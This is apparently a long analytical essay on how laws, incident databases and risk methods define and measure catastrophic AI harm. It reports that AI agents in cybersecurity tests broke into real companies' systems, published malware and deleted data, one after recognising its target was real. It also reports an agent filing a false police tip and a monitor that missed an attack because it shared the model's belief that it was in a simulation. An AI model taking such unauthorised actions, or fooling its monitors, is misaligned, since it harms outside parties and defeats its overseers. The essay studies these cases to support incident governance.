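**A grid failure caused by an agent under the user's control.** In the earlier example of a power failure, the agent's error led to 120 deaths and sent 3,000 people to hospital. This harm is far above the threshold and plainly came from one incident. But the grid company had authorised the agent to operate the equipment, so this was not a cyberattack. Murder and assault generally require a guilty state of mind, which an honest mistake lacks. The engineers could have switched the agent off at any time, so it did not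 evade control. The list therefore excludes the blackout, and the developer would not have to report it as a critical safety incident. If the agent had locked the engineers out before causing the same 120 deaths, the definition would have covered the blackout.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Both laws set the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

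Two law firms describe the New York definition differently. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats New York's and California's definitions of catastrophic risk as identical. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes an added condition that evading control must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". California applies those words to deceptive models in its definition of a critical safety incident, but not to evading control. If Wiley's quotation is right, New York's clause is partly circular, because a developer would have to identify a higher catastrophic risk to decide whether a catastrophic risk exists. Both versions of the definition give the same result in all four cases.

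Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists it with the Californian and New York laws as sharing core priorities with international approaches to regulation. Laws with the same priorities can set different thresholds, so California's figures may not apply in Illinois.

### The European definitions

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its outcome. It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

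- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list contains no kinds of model conduct, so the hospital deaths and the blackout both qualify. The disruption may not have been "irreversible", since engineers eventually restored the grid, but a single death is enough to qualify. Whether the thefts and the trading loss qualify depends on what counts as serious harm to property. The wider coverage comes with a much lower threshold. The "serious incident" category was meant to identify events to report to a regulator, not to define catastrophe. Using it to define catastrophe would put a single death in the same class as a million deaths, as the American military standard does.

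The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms are more exact. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, sets graduated thresholds for failures of computer systems. According to Gomez and colleagues, these include:

- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
- effects in at least two EU member states;
- a financial impact above €100,000.

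DORA also requires firms to add together related incidents that share a root cause. If an AI law had the same rule, the three million thefts from one faulty update would count together, which would largely settle the argument over "a single incident". The parties would still have to agree on the root cause, which can be hard when copies of one model run in different products with different instructions.

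### Precise definitions and broad ones

A precise threshold is easy to apply but misses harms that it does not count. Gomez and colleagues note that under SB 53, a data breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm could be quite serious and still fall below both of California's figures.

The European wording has the opposite problem. Before a developer can use "infringement of obligations" as a trigger, it has to identify every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of infringement in the data it holds. Even "serious harm to a person's health" requires a scale of seriousness that developers do not have. Gomez and colleagues consider DORA a workable compromise because its thresholds are based on several things a firm can observe.

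That works for a bank partly because it knows who its clients are and when its systems went down. An AI developer may see its model give dangerous advice but never learn whether anyone acted on it. Both SB 53 and the EU AI Act usually require actual harm before a developer must report. Gomez and colleagues propose that a few kinds of event, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of developer control, should trigger a report even if no harm has occurred. They take the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, took a similar approach. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts four triggers for a critical safety incident in the bill, three of which require no harm.

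Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applied them to ten documented incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert and three required no response. One of the five was the use of the image generator Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. No single image would have reached the threshold, but the criteria allowed the researchers to group incidents with a common root cause.

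Even with grouping, the image case reached only level 3 of 5 in each category of harm when the researchers used numerical descriptions of severity, and escalation normally required level 4. Several moderate harms in different categories did not add up to a severe one, so the decision to escalate must have rested partly on judgement. The researchers were also testing their own criteria, but their criticisms of SB 53 and the EU AI Act come mostly from reading the texts and hold up without the test.

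Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate of harms that are always present at a low level, as banks do with fraud losses. This avoids having to say when an incident began, but it requires agreed categories of harm and a reliable baseline, and AI regulators have neither yet.

### What counts as one event

The same agent can look safe or dangerous depending on which event's probability an analyst reports. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) illustrates this with a weather forecast. A "40% chance of rain" could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of days with that forecast, or that it rains for 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

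The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but does not specify which event the probability refers to. A single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year is much higher because it accumulates across all users and days.

The answers can differ widely for the purchasing agent. Suppose its copies make 30 billion purchases a year, and one in 10,000 is a $500 theft.

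| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given purchase is a theft | 0.01% |
| At least one theft occurs during the year | Practically 100% |
| The year's thefts total more than $1 billion | Practically 100% |
| A single theft exceeds $1 billion | Practically zero |

All four rows describe the same agent. An honest company could publish the first or the last row and leave readers thinking that little was wrong. Gasiola and colleagues call deliberately choosing a convenient interpretation "risk hacking", and they worry about it because the EU AI Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies. They recommend that regulators require estimates under several interpretations.

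A legal definition has to specify two units. One is the exposure over which the probability is measured, such as a purchase or a year. The other is the amount of activity over which the harm is added up. SB 53 sets the second at "a single incident" and omits the first. A law that specified one year of use for both would cover the thefts, but it would also count many ordinary nuisances as catastrophes. The exposure is easier to specify, and there seems to be no good reason to leave it out. A regulator could keep the single-incident rule and still require the probability of at least one such incident in a year.

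Psychological harm is a real example. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Gomez and colleagues note is roughly 500,000 people. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their condition, and many would presumably have shown the same signs without it. To estimate the harm, an analyst would need to know how many more people became ill, or became worse, because they used ChatGPT.

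### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 California's threshold became central to an argument about when a government may stop an AI model. Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

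Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would have had to make its case in federal court. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who examine the models. The court would also have had to weigh how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

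TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be a problem, but any cut-off has cases just below it. The threshold's new purpose matters more. Under SB 53 it helps determine what developers must assess and report, whereas under the draft, officials would have had to convince a judge that a particular model was about to cause harm on that scale, when almost no data exist on such events. The draft's word "imminent" also made the test stricter than California's "material", and its list of causes would have prevented Commerce from blocking an agent likely to cause a blackout by mistake.

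Hashim also criticised the draft as rigid. Commerce could never have set standards for what counts as a safe model, and the bill would have overridden state laws such as SB 53, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. That is a serious weakness in a law built on a list of causes, because someone has to be able to extend the list when a new kind of harm appears. But Hashim credited the draft with good provisions on company security, and with ways of handling escaped models and automated AI research.

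The draft also set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind the bill, which calls on governments and industry to set such standards.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that the threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law" and would not free companies from liability. He wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, but with protection against abuse of a substantial power. He conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" but did not propose new figures. He also promised to rewrite the provisions that overrode state law.

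Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, found the reply inadequate. He agreed that the thresholds were too high, though he described them as a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. He argued that the government should be able to withdraw a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI cannot be undone. His argument is strongest for a model that may escape control, since a ruling could come too late, and weaker for a model whose likely harm is a $1 billion loss, which a court could still order someone to repay.

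In November, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay with a section of proposed principles for AI legislation. Amodei writes there that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A legal duty to do so would need an agreed list of warning signs, but officials could enforce it without first predicting how many people the model would kill.

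## Incident taxonomies: classifying harms that have already occurred

The people who run AI incident databases collect reports of events that have already happened, decide which ones describe an AI incident, and sort them by cause, kind of harm, victim and severity, using a scheme called an incident taxonomy. Catastrophes are rare or absent in these records, so they help with catastrophic risk mainly if we can learn about large events from small ones.

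### How an event becomes a record

Most records begin as news stories. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from the public and has editors who look for more. The OECD runs a monitor that scans the news automatically.

Next, a person or an automated system decides whether the story describes an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as an injury or a breach of rights, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm but has not.

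The OECD's monitor uses a language model to apply this distinction. The OECD's entry *Anthropic's Claude Mitos AI Withheld Over Cybersecurity Risks and Unauthorized Access* (2026) describes a model with strong hacking abilities. Unauthorised users had already got into the system, but no one had reported any harm, so the entry counts as a hazard.

Records of the same event then have to be grouped. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines the two databases with a third, AIAAIC, and arrives at 1,901 incidents. A language model groups the records, treating one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident. When a match is uncertain, it keeps the records separate. This is sensible because a wrong merge would erase an incident while a missed merge only leaves a duplicate, but the duplicates raise the total.

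Incident totals depend heavily on how a database collects reports and what it counts. By late 2026, the AI Incident Database listed 1,700 incidents, while the OECD's monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. Most of the tenfold gap probably comes from the OECD's automatic collection and its inclusion of hazards. One OECD entry is a study in which agents in a simulation developed their own shorthand.

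### Coding cause, harm and severity

Coders can describe one incident in several ways, and the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies for this reason.

- **Goals, Methods and Failures** records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. Coders mark each answer as known or potential.
- **MIT's causal taxonomy** records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.
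- **MIT's domain taxonomy** sorts incidents into seven areas, such as discrimination and malicious use, with 24 subdivisions.
- **The CSET harm framework** comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. It requires an AI system, an affected entity, a harm and a link between the system and the harm.

The hardest requirement to meet is the link between the AI and the harm. In CSET's example, a child dials a random number on a phone with a built-in AI assistant and runs up a large bill, but the AI did not cause the bill. The framework also grades harms by how real they are. An occurred harm has already happened. A probable harm threatens identifiable people or organisations through a system already in use. An implied harm has some evidence behind it, and a speculative harm depends on systems that do not exist, such as an American AI that launches nuclear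 weapons by accident.

Severity needs its own scale. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten kinds of harm. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. These incidents come from the AI Incident Database, so the two sources' counts are not independent.

### How often coders agree

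MIT's researchers asked two experts to code the same ten incidents separately. For severity they measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the experts scored 0.31 for agreement on severity, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Their squared disagreement was 69% of what chance would have produced. They agreed more about which EU AI Act risk level applied, scoring 0.56, but that figure is based on only ten ratings.

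Several language models matched the experts on severity, but this is a low standard because the experts agreed so little. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time, though consistent answers can still be wrong. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models at first agreed with the experts' joint answer less than expected by chance. Longer instructions raised Opus 4.6 to the human level, but the researchers had used the same ten incidents to write and test those instructions.

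Larger samples also show that some features of incidents are easier to code consistently than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and checks agreement between coders on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm, but only moderate on how the system had failed and which incidents to flag as worst cases, the two judgments that the study of catastrophes depends on most.

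*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking harms without giving them numerical values. This avoids assuming that the step from 2 to 3 on a severity scale equals the step from 4 to 5. But it does not help when coders disagree about the order, and a ranking does not show whether the worst incident was twice or a thousand times as bad as the next.

### Two agent incidents of 2026

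In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases on July 30, and the company added a fourth in September. According to their instructions, the Claude models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Another copied a real company's user data and deleted some of its records.

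The second case is much smaller. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police learned of this only on October 7, when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in their records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

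The table gives one defensible coding of each case. The severity row uses MIT's scale, which builds on CSET's framework.

| Field | Break-ins during tests | False tip |
|---|---|---|
| MIT: who caused it | AI, though people misconfigured the test | AI |
| MIT: intent | Disputed | Deliberate act, with no sign of intent to harm |
| MIT: timing | Before deployment | After the model's release, in a company exercise |
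| CSET: affected entity | The companies whose systems the models entered | The police, and potentially a victim's family |
| CSET: status of the harm | Occurred | Probable at most |
| Severity | Perhaps 2 or 3 | 1 |

Even the simple fields cause problems. People outside the company were hurt, although "before deployment" suggests that they could not have been. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), the record for the malicious software, lists Anthropic and its testing partner as the system's deployers.

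The entry for intent changed within six weeks. In July, Anthropic considered the cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that reading and instead blamed biased reasoning, in which the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. One model had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the exercise allowed it. The harm to the companies was the same under both readings, but someone classifying the incidents in August would have recorded a different cause from someone classifying them in October.

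Counting incidents is also difficult, because one database entry can cover several test runs or several victims. Anthropic's four incidents have four numbers in the AI Incident Database but involved seven test runs, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same target. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during one evaluation, and the database records this under a single number. Dates can also mislead. The database lists Anthropic's fourth incident under September 9, the day it was disclosed, although it happened in January.

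### What a low severity score hides

The false tip belongs near the bottom of any scale of actual harm. A coder could reasonably rate it below another incident in the same database, in which an AI system reportedly skipped and misread students' names at a college graduation. But the tip shows that an agent could give false information to the police without anyone approving it, and that nearly 12 weeks could pass before the police knew. A more plausible tip might have got past the spam check and sent detectives after an innocent person.

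Luck partly explains why one of the break-ins was not more severe. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic re-ran the model from earlier points in the episode, it continued the attack in most runs. The database includes only the original run.

Gomez and colleagues met the same problem when they tested their criteria for escalating incidents. Security researchers had found an exposed database containing about 1.5 million access tokens from a platform for AI agents. The actual harm rated 2 or 3 out of 5, but the potential harm if someone had exploited the tokens rated 4 or 5. The case met only a separate criterion for near misses, which triggered an alert instead of a full escalation. Such a criterion at least flags the event, but it doesn't estimate how close the event came to causing the greater harm.

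### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers estimate how close an incident came to catastrophe. They study precursors, which are events that did little harm but share part of their causal chain with a catastrophe. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that calculates, for each serious fault at a reactor, the chance that it would have led to core damage.

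The analyst places the event on the plant's event tree. Whatever failed in reality counts as failed, with a probability of 1. The remaining safety systems, or barriers, keep their ordinary chances of failing. If E is the event and two barriers remain, then

P(core damage | E) = P(barrier 1 fails | E) × P(barrier 2 fails | E and barrier 1 has failed)

Suppose a valve sticks open. Operators miss the fault 1 time in 20, and when they miss it, the backup cooling fails 1 time in 500. The chance of core damage is then 1 in 10,000, even if nobody is hurt and the plant restarts the next week. The commission classifies an event as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in 1,000,000, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

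Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years observed gives a rough accident rate. Twenty such valve faults in 1,000 reactor-years would imply 20 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 1,000, or two core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. The estimate leaves out accidents that would begin in ways not yet seen, but it uses far more information than a count of zero accidents.

### What a version for AI agents would need

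Anthropic's investigation already includes some of the right kind of data. When the company re-ran its models in a simulated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught two.

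For a rough illustration, suppose that this monitor had been running live and could have stopped a test, and that the outside company's own defences fail one time in ten. The last figure is invented. The chance of serious damage from a similar test would be

0.8 × 1/3 × 0.1 ≈ 2.7%

But this calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, and Anthropic found evidence that they do not. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the same reasoning that led the model to continue also led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. If the monitor fails whenever the model reasons this way, the middle term becomes 1 and the result rises to 8%. Jackson and colleagues note that language models can fail in ways that mask the errors in their output, so analysts should expect such links between barriers.

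An AI precursor programme would need these failure rates for every barrier, measured in cases where the earlier barriers have failed. It would also need complete logs, access to the model for re-runs, and a count of how often agents have been in similar situations. Simulated re-runs are imperfect evidence, because a model may behave differently when it believes the environment is simulated. In Anthropic's tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

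The accident itself is harder to specify. Reactor analysts all use core damage as the endpoint, and each plant has event trees leading to it. An analyst of AI agents can choose a severity class, such as more than 50 deaths, but nobody has an event tree from a break-in at a software company to 50 deaths. The calculation above therefore stops at "serious damage".

Few people are collecting data on near misses in AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking them, although other high-risk industries have such systems. Laws that require reporting only after harm occurs would not fill this gap.

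### Why the counts are not rates

An incident database counts harms but not the tasks agents performed, so it can't be used alone to calculate how often tasks lead to harm. It can show that 20 agents deleted someone's files, but not whether that happened in a thousand tasks or a billion. The OECD reports on its website that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share also depends on how much journalists write about other AI topics, so it could fall while the risk per task rose.

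Even a company with full logs has to choose the denominator of an incident rate carefully. Anthropic found its first three incidents, comprising six test runs, in about 141,000 transcripts of security tests where it thought a model could have reached the internet, a rate of about one run in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven runs in all, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the larger set includes a vast number of tasks that gave the model little chance to break into anything.

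Reporting is selective as well. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, which has about 0.02% of the world's population. Atherton (2026), the database's editor, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he had noticed reports of manipulated media around the country's election and then worked backward through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. Many other small countries would presumably yield as many cases if someone looked.

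Developers see most incidents first but, as Gomez and colleagues observe, have the least incentive to report them. The companies whose systems Claude entered apparently did not notice. Anthropic found the cases by searching its own records, and its first search missed one.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That is probably right for common harms such as scams. It is less reliable for the most severe harms, where a count may include only a handful of cases, so one doubtful attribution can change it.

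One record from the same summer concerns Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people. If a coder attributed even one in a thousand of those deaths to the missing alerts, the incident would exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but a coder who attributed them all to the earthquake would record none. Nobody knows how many people would have left their homes in time if warned, so coders cannot resolve this from the news reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that such uncertainty is unavoidable.

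The categories come from past incidents. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. There is a similar gap for agents. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the main public databases have no explicit field for the mechanism of an agent's failure. The registry adds one and marks the cases that its list of mechanisms does not cover. That is good practice because a growing number of marked cases would show that the list is out of date.

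### The Lucretius problem

The essayist Nassim Taleb uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the belief that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. The name refers to the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that people assume the largest thing of any kind they have seen is the largest that exists. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, engineers originally allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height measured at a nearby port in 1960. The operator later raised the figure to 5.7 metres, but the tsunami that struck in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

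A short calculation shows how weak the belief is. Suppose a database holds n incidents, and the next m incidents come from the same process, with no tendency to be milder or worse. The worst of all n + m incidents is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that it is still to come is

m ÷ (n + m)

When the AI Incident Database doubles from 1,700 incidents to 3,400, there is a 50% chance that the worst incident will be among the new ones, even if AI has become no more dangerous. This calculation doesn't predict how much worse that incident would be than the worst so far. It also assumes that the danger stays constant, which is optimistic because agents are gaining abilities and access to more systems.

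Precursors are a partial answer, because they can show how an accident worse than any on record could happen. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at 9% of full power, someone closed off the valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos warning that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, on a reactor from the same manufacturer running near full power. Operators there also cut back the cooling, and about half the core melted.

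The Ohio event would have ranked near the bottom of a severity scale but near the top in an analysis of the remaining barriers. The break-ins of 2026 may be similar, since the same reckless behavior by a model connected to a hospital or a power grid could do far more damage. But precursors extend the record only to accidents whose first steps have already occurred and been noticed, so analysts have to imagine the others.

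## Scenario sets: describing catastrophes that have not occurred

Analysts assess disasters that have never happened by writing scenarios, and the scenarios in one assessment form its scenario set. Safety engineers have systematic methods for building these sets, and insurers and nuclear regulators have used fixed sets for years. But nobody has found a way to prove that a set is complete, meaning that it includes every important way the harm could occur.

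### Forward from a starting event

In the earlier example, an agent's error left ten million people without electricity for a week. An event tree for that blackout starts with the error. Suppose the agent ordered a healthy high-voltage line to be disconnected on a hot afternoon, when the neighbouring lines were already near their limits. Three safeguards could still have prevented a long blackout, and the analyst asks whether each one works.

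| Does an operator reject the order? | Does automatic protection contain the overload? | Can engineers restart the grid within a day? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Not needed | No outage |
| No | Yes | Not needed | Local outage |
| No | No | Yes | Ten million people without power for up to a day |
| No | No | No | Ten million people without power for longer, and more deaths |

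The tree has four branches instead of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no answers, because each safeguard matters only when the earlier ones have failed. Analysts can then put a probability on each answer.

Working forward from a starting event can reveal harms that nobody was looking for, such as a water company's pumps stopping on the second day. But someone has to think of the starting event, and with an open-ended agent there is no fixed list of actions to pick it from.

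### Backward from a loss

A fault tree for the same blackout starts with the result, "ten million people lose power for a week", and works back to what could cause it. Logical gates connect the causes. Below an AND gate, every condition must hold. Below an OR gate, any one is enough. Here an AND gate joins a widespread outage to a failed restart, and each of those has an OR gate of its own:

- **Widespread outage:** the agent disconnects the wrong lines, or it schedules too little generation, or an intruder sends commands through it.
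- **Failed restart:** the restart plan relies on the same agent, or the overload has destroyed transformers that take weeks to replace.

Pairing one cause of the outage with one cause of the failed restart gives six combinations. Engineers call each a minimal cut set, meaning a group of failures just large enough to produce the loss. The most worrying combination is an agent that disconnects the wrong lines and a restart plan that relies on the same agent, because a single fault could cause both the outage and the failed restart. Giving the restart its own software would remove this combination.

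This method suits analysts who know which loss they fear but not how it would begin. They could even start from a severity class such as "more than 50 deaths", but they would then have to list every way an agent could cause that many deaths at the next level of the tree.

### From unsafe actions in a system of people and machines

Event trees and fault trees mostly track failures, but accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with such accidents in mind. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, then draws who controls what. At the grid company, managers instruct the operators, the operators supervise the agent, and the agent commands the switches, while measurements travel back up the chain.

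Next, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. For "disconnect this line", STPA suggests four possibilities:

- The agent fails to disconnect an overloaded line, which overheats.
- It disconnects a healthy line when the neighbouring lines cannot carry the extra load.
- It disconnects a line before the replacement is ready.
- It leaves a line disconnected for too long.

Finally, the analyst asks why a person or system would take the harmful action. Suppose a repair crew opens a switch by hand and forgets to record it. The agent then plans from an outdated map of the grid and gives an order that would be correct if the map were current. The operator approves the order because the control-room display uses the same data. An analyst looking for broken equipment could easily miss this scenario, because no equipment broke. Outdated information contributed to a blackout in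 August 2003 that cut power to about 50 million people, after an alarm system in an Ohio control room stopped working without the operators noticing.

Chin recommends traditional techniques for risks that develop linearly, and STPA for those with feedback loops and cascading effects. Analyzing an agent that runs a power grid probably requires both. STPA, however, depends on an accurate diagram of who controls what. A grid company can supply one, but an agent that opens accounts, hires people and starts other agents changes those control relationships as it works.

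### Searching by what an agent can do and reach

Analysts tend to start with dangers that people already discuss. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the properties of the AI system instead of from known attacks. Its framework has four top-level categories, shown here with questions an assessor might ask about the grid agent.

| Category | What it covers | A question about the grid agent |
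|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Could it plan further ahead than its supervisors can follow? |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows | Does it know the weak points of the protective equipment? |
| Affordances | What it can reach and use | Can it send commands without approval? |
| Impact domains | Where the harm occurs: individuals, society or the biosphere | Which hospitals and water companies depend on this grid? |

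Four more levels sit below these categories, narrowing from groups of properties to individual hazards. The upper levels are meant to cover everything in outline. The hazards at the bottom are only examples, and assessors must add their own for the system they are studying. They can adapt hazards from other fields. For instance, MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques, includes phishing, which an assessor could adapt to cover AI-written messages tailored to each victim.

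To find new hazards, assessors imagine one property of the agent at its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed and ask what becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. For example, better planning may add little danger while an operator checks every command, but permission to act without approval could be enough to let the agent cause a blackout with the planning skill it already has. Assessors also examine combinations of properties, since a hazard may arise only when two are present at once.

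The framework separates harms of incompetence, such as when an agent misreads a sensor and cuts off a city, from harms of competence, such as when an agent ordered to reduce costs does so by cutting off districts that are expensive to serve. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harms of competence to be larger, and consider them harder to predict because the system passes the usual checks for errors.

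They say that listing every possible harm is impossible, and they deliberately favour breadth over detail, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than a precise answer to the wrong one. That seems a sensible choice for an open-ended agent. The categories make an assessor consider the agent's email account even if no known attack has used one. But the assessor still has to imagine what the agent might do with it, and few people would have predicted that agents running vending machines would use email to fix prices.

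The categories also overlap on purpose, to make a hazard harder to miss. The same hazard can therefore appear in several categories, so anyone adding up probabilities has to remove the duplicates first.

### Pricing one invented attack

A narrow scenario set can still be useful. Insurers usually predict losses from past claims, but large terrorist attacks are too rare for that. The federal government shares insurers' losses from terrorism under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Every year since 2017, the Treasury has asked insurers what one hypothetical attack would cost them. The scenario is new each year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

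Carpenter and colleagues reprint the scenario from the 2024 exercise. At 11 a.m. on Tuesday, September 19, 2023, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta and releases 15,000 curies of caesium-137, a radioactive metal. The blast spreads the caesium over 200 metres, and a wind of 5 to 10 miles per hour carries it about 10 kilometres northeast. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and medical costs of employees in the area.

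Each insurer reports a total and divides it among itself, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government. The U.S. Treasury does not ask how likely the attack is. The answers in the Treasury's 2024 report add up to about $10.1 billion for Atlanta. More than half of that falls on captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. The table combines that report with the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

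| Exercise | Setting | Total insured loss | Government's share | Part of that share paid to larger US insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas | $4.3 billion | $1.5 billion | None |
| 2024 | Atlanta | $10.1 billion | $4.5 billion | None |
| 2025 | Newark | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion | None |
| 2026 | Ashburn, Virginia | $14.6 billion | $4.8 billion | $1.1 billion |

The form for the latest exercise, the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), describes terrorists exploding a hijacked cargo jet above a cluster of data centres while malware disables a large cloud provider. It specifies that a quarter of the service is back after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and all of it after a week. Cyber losses make up nearly nine-tenths of the total losses.

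Even with this much detail, the totals are incomplete. The Treasury excludes small insurers, and it normally leaves out liability claims because it considers them too difficult to project. Uninsured losses do not appear either.

Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The earlier paper by Carpenter and colleagues would also have underwriters estimate how likely each scenario is. One team would write the scenarios, a separate community of underwriters would assess them, and the process would repeat. Keeping the two groups apart is a good idea because a detailed story can seem more probable than it is.

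### Detail makes a scenario easier to price and less probable

Most of the details in the Atlanta scenario help to determine the loss. The wind direction determines which neighbourhoods the caesium reaches, and the hour determines how many people are at work. But every detail also excludes attacks that differ from it. For any two conditions A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

so adding a condition can never make a scenario more probable. The table applies this to the blackout. The probabilities are invented, and each row keeps the conditions of the rows above.

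| Description | Probability per year | Plausible loss |
|---|---|---|
| An agent causes a blackout | 1 in 100 | Under $1 million to $2 trillion |
| About ten million people lose power | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million to $300 billion |
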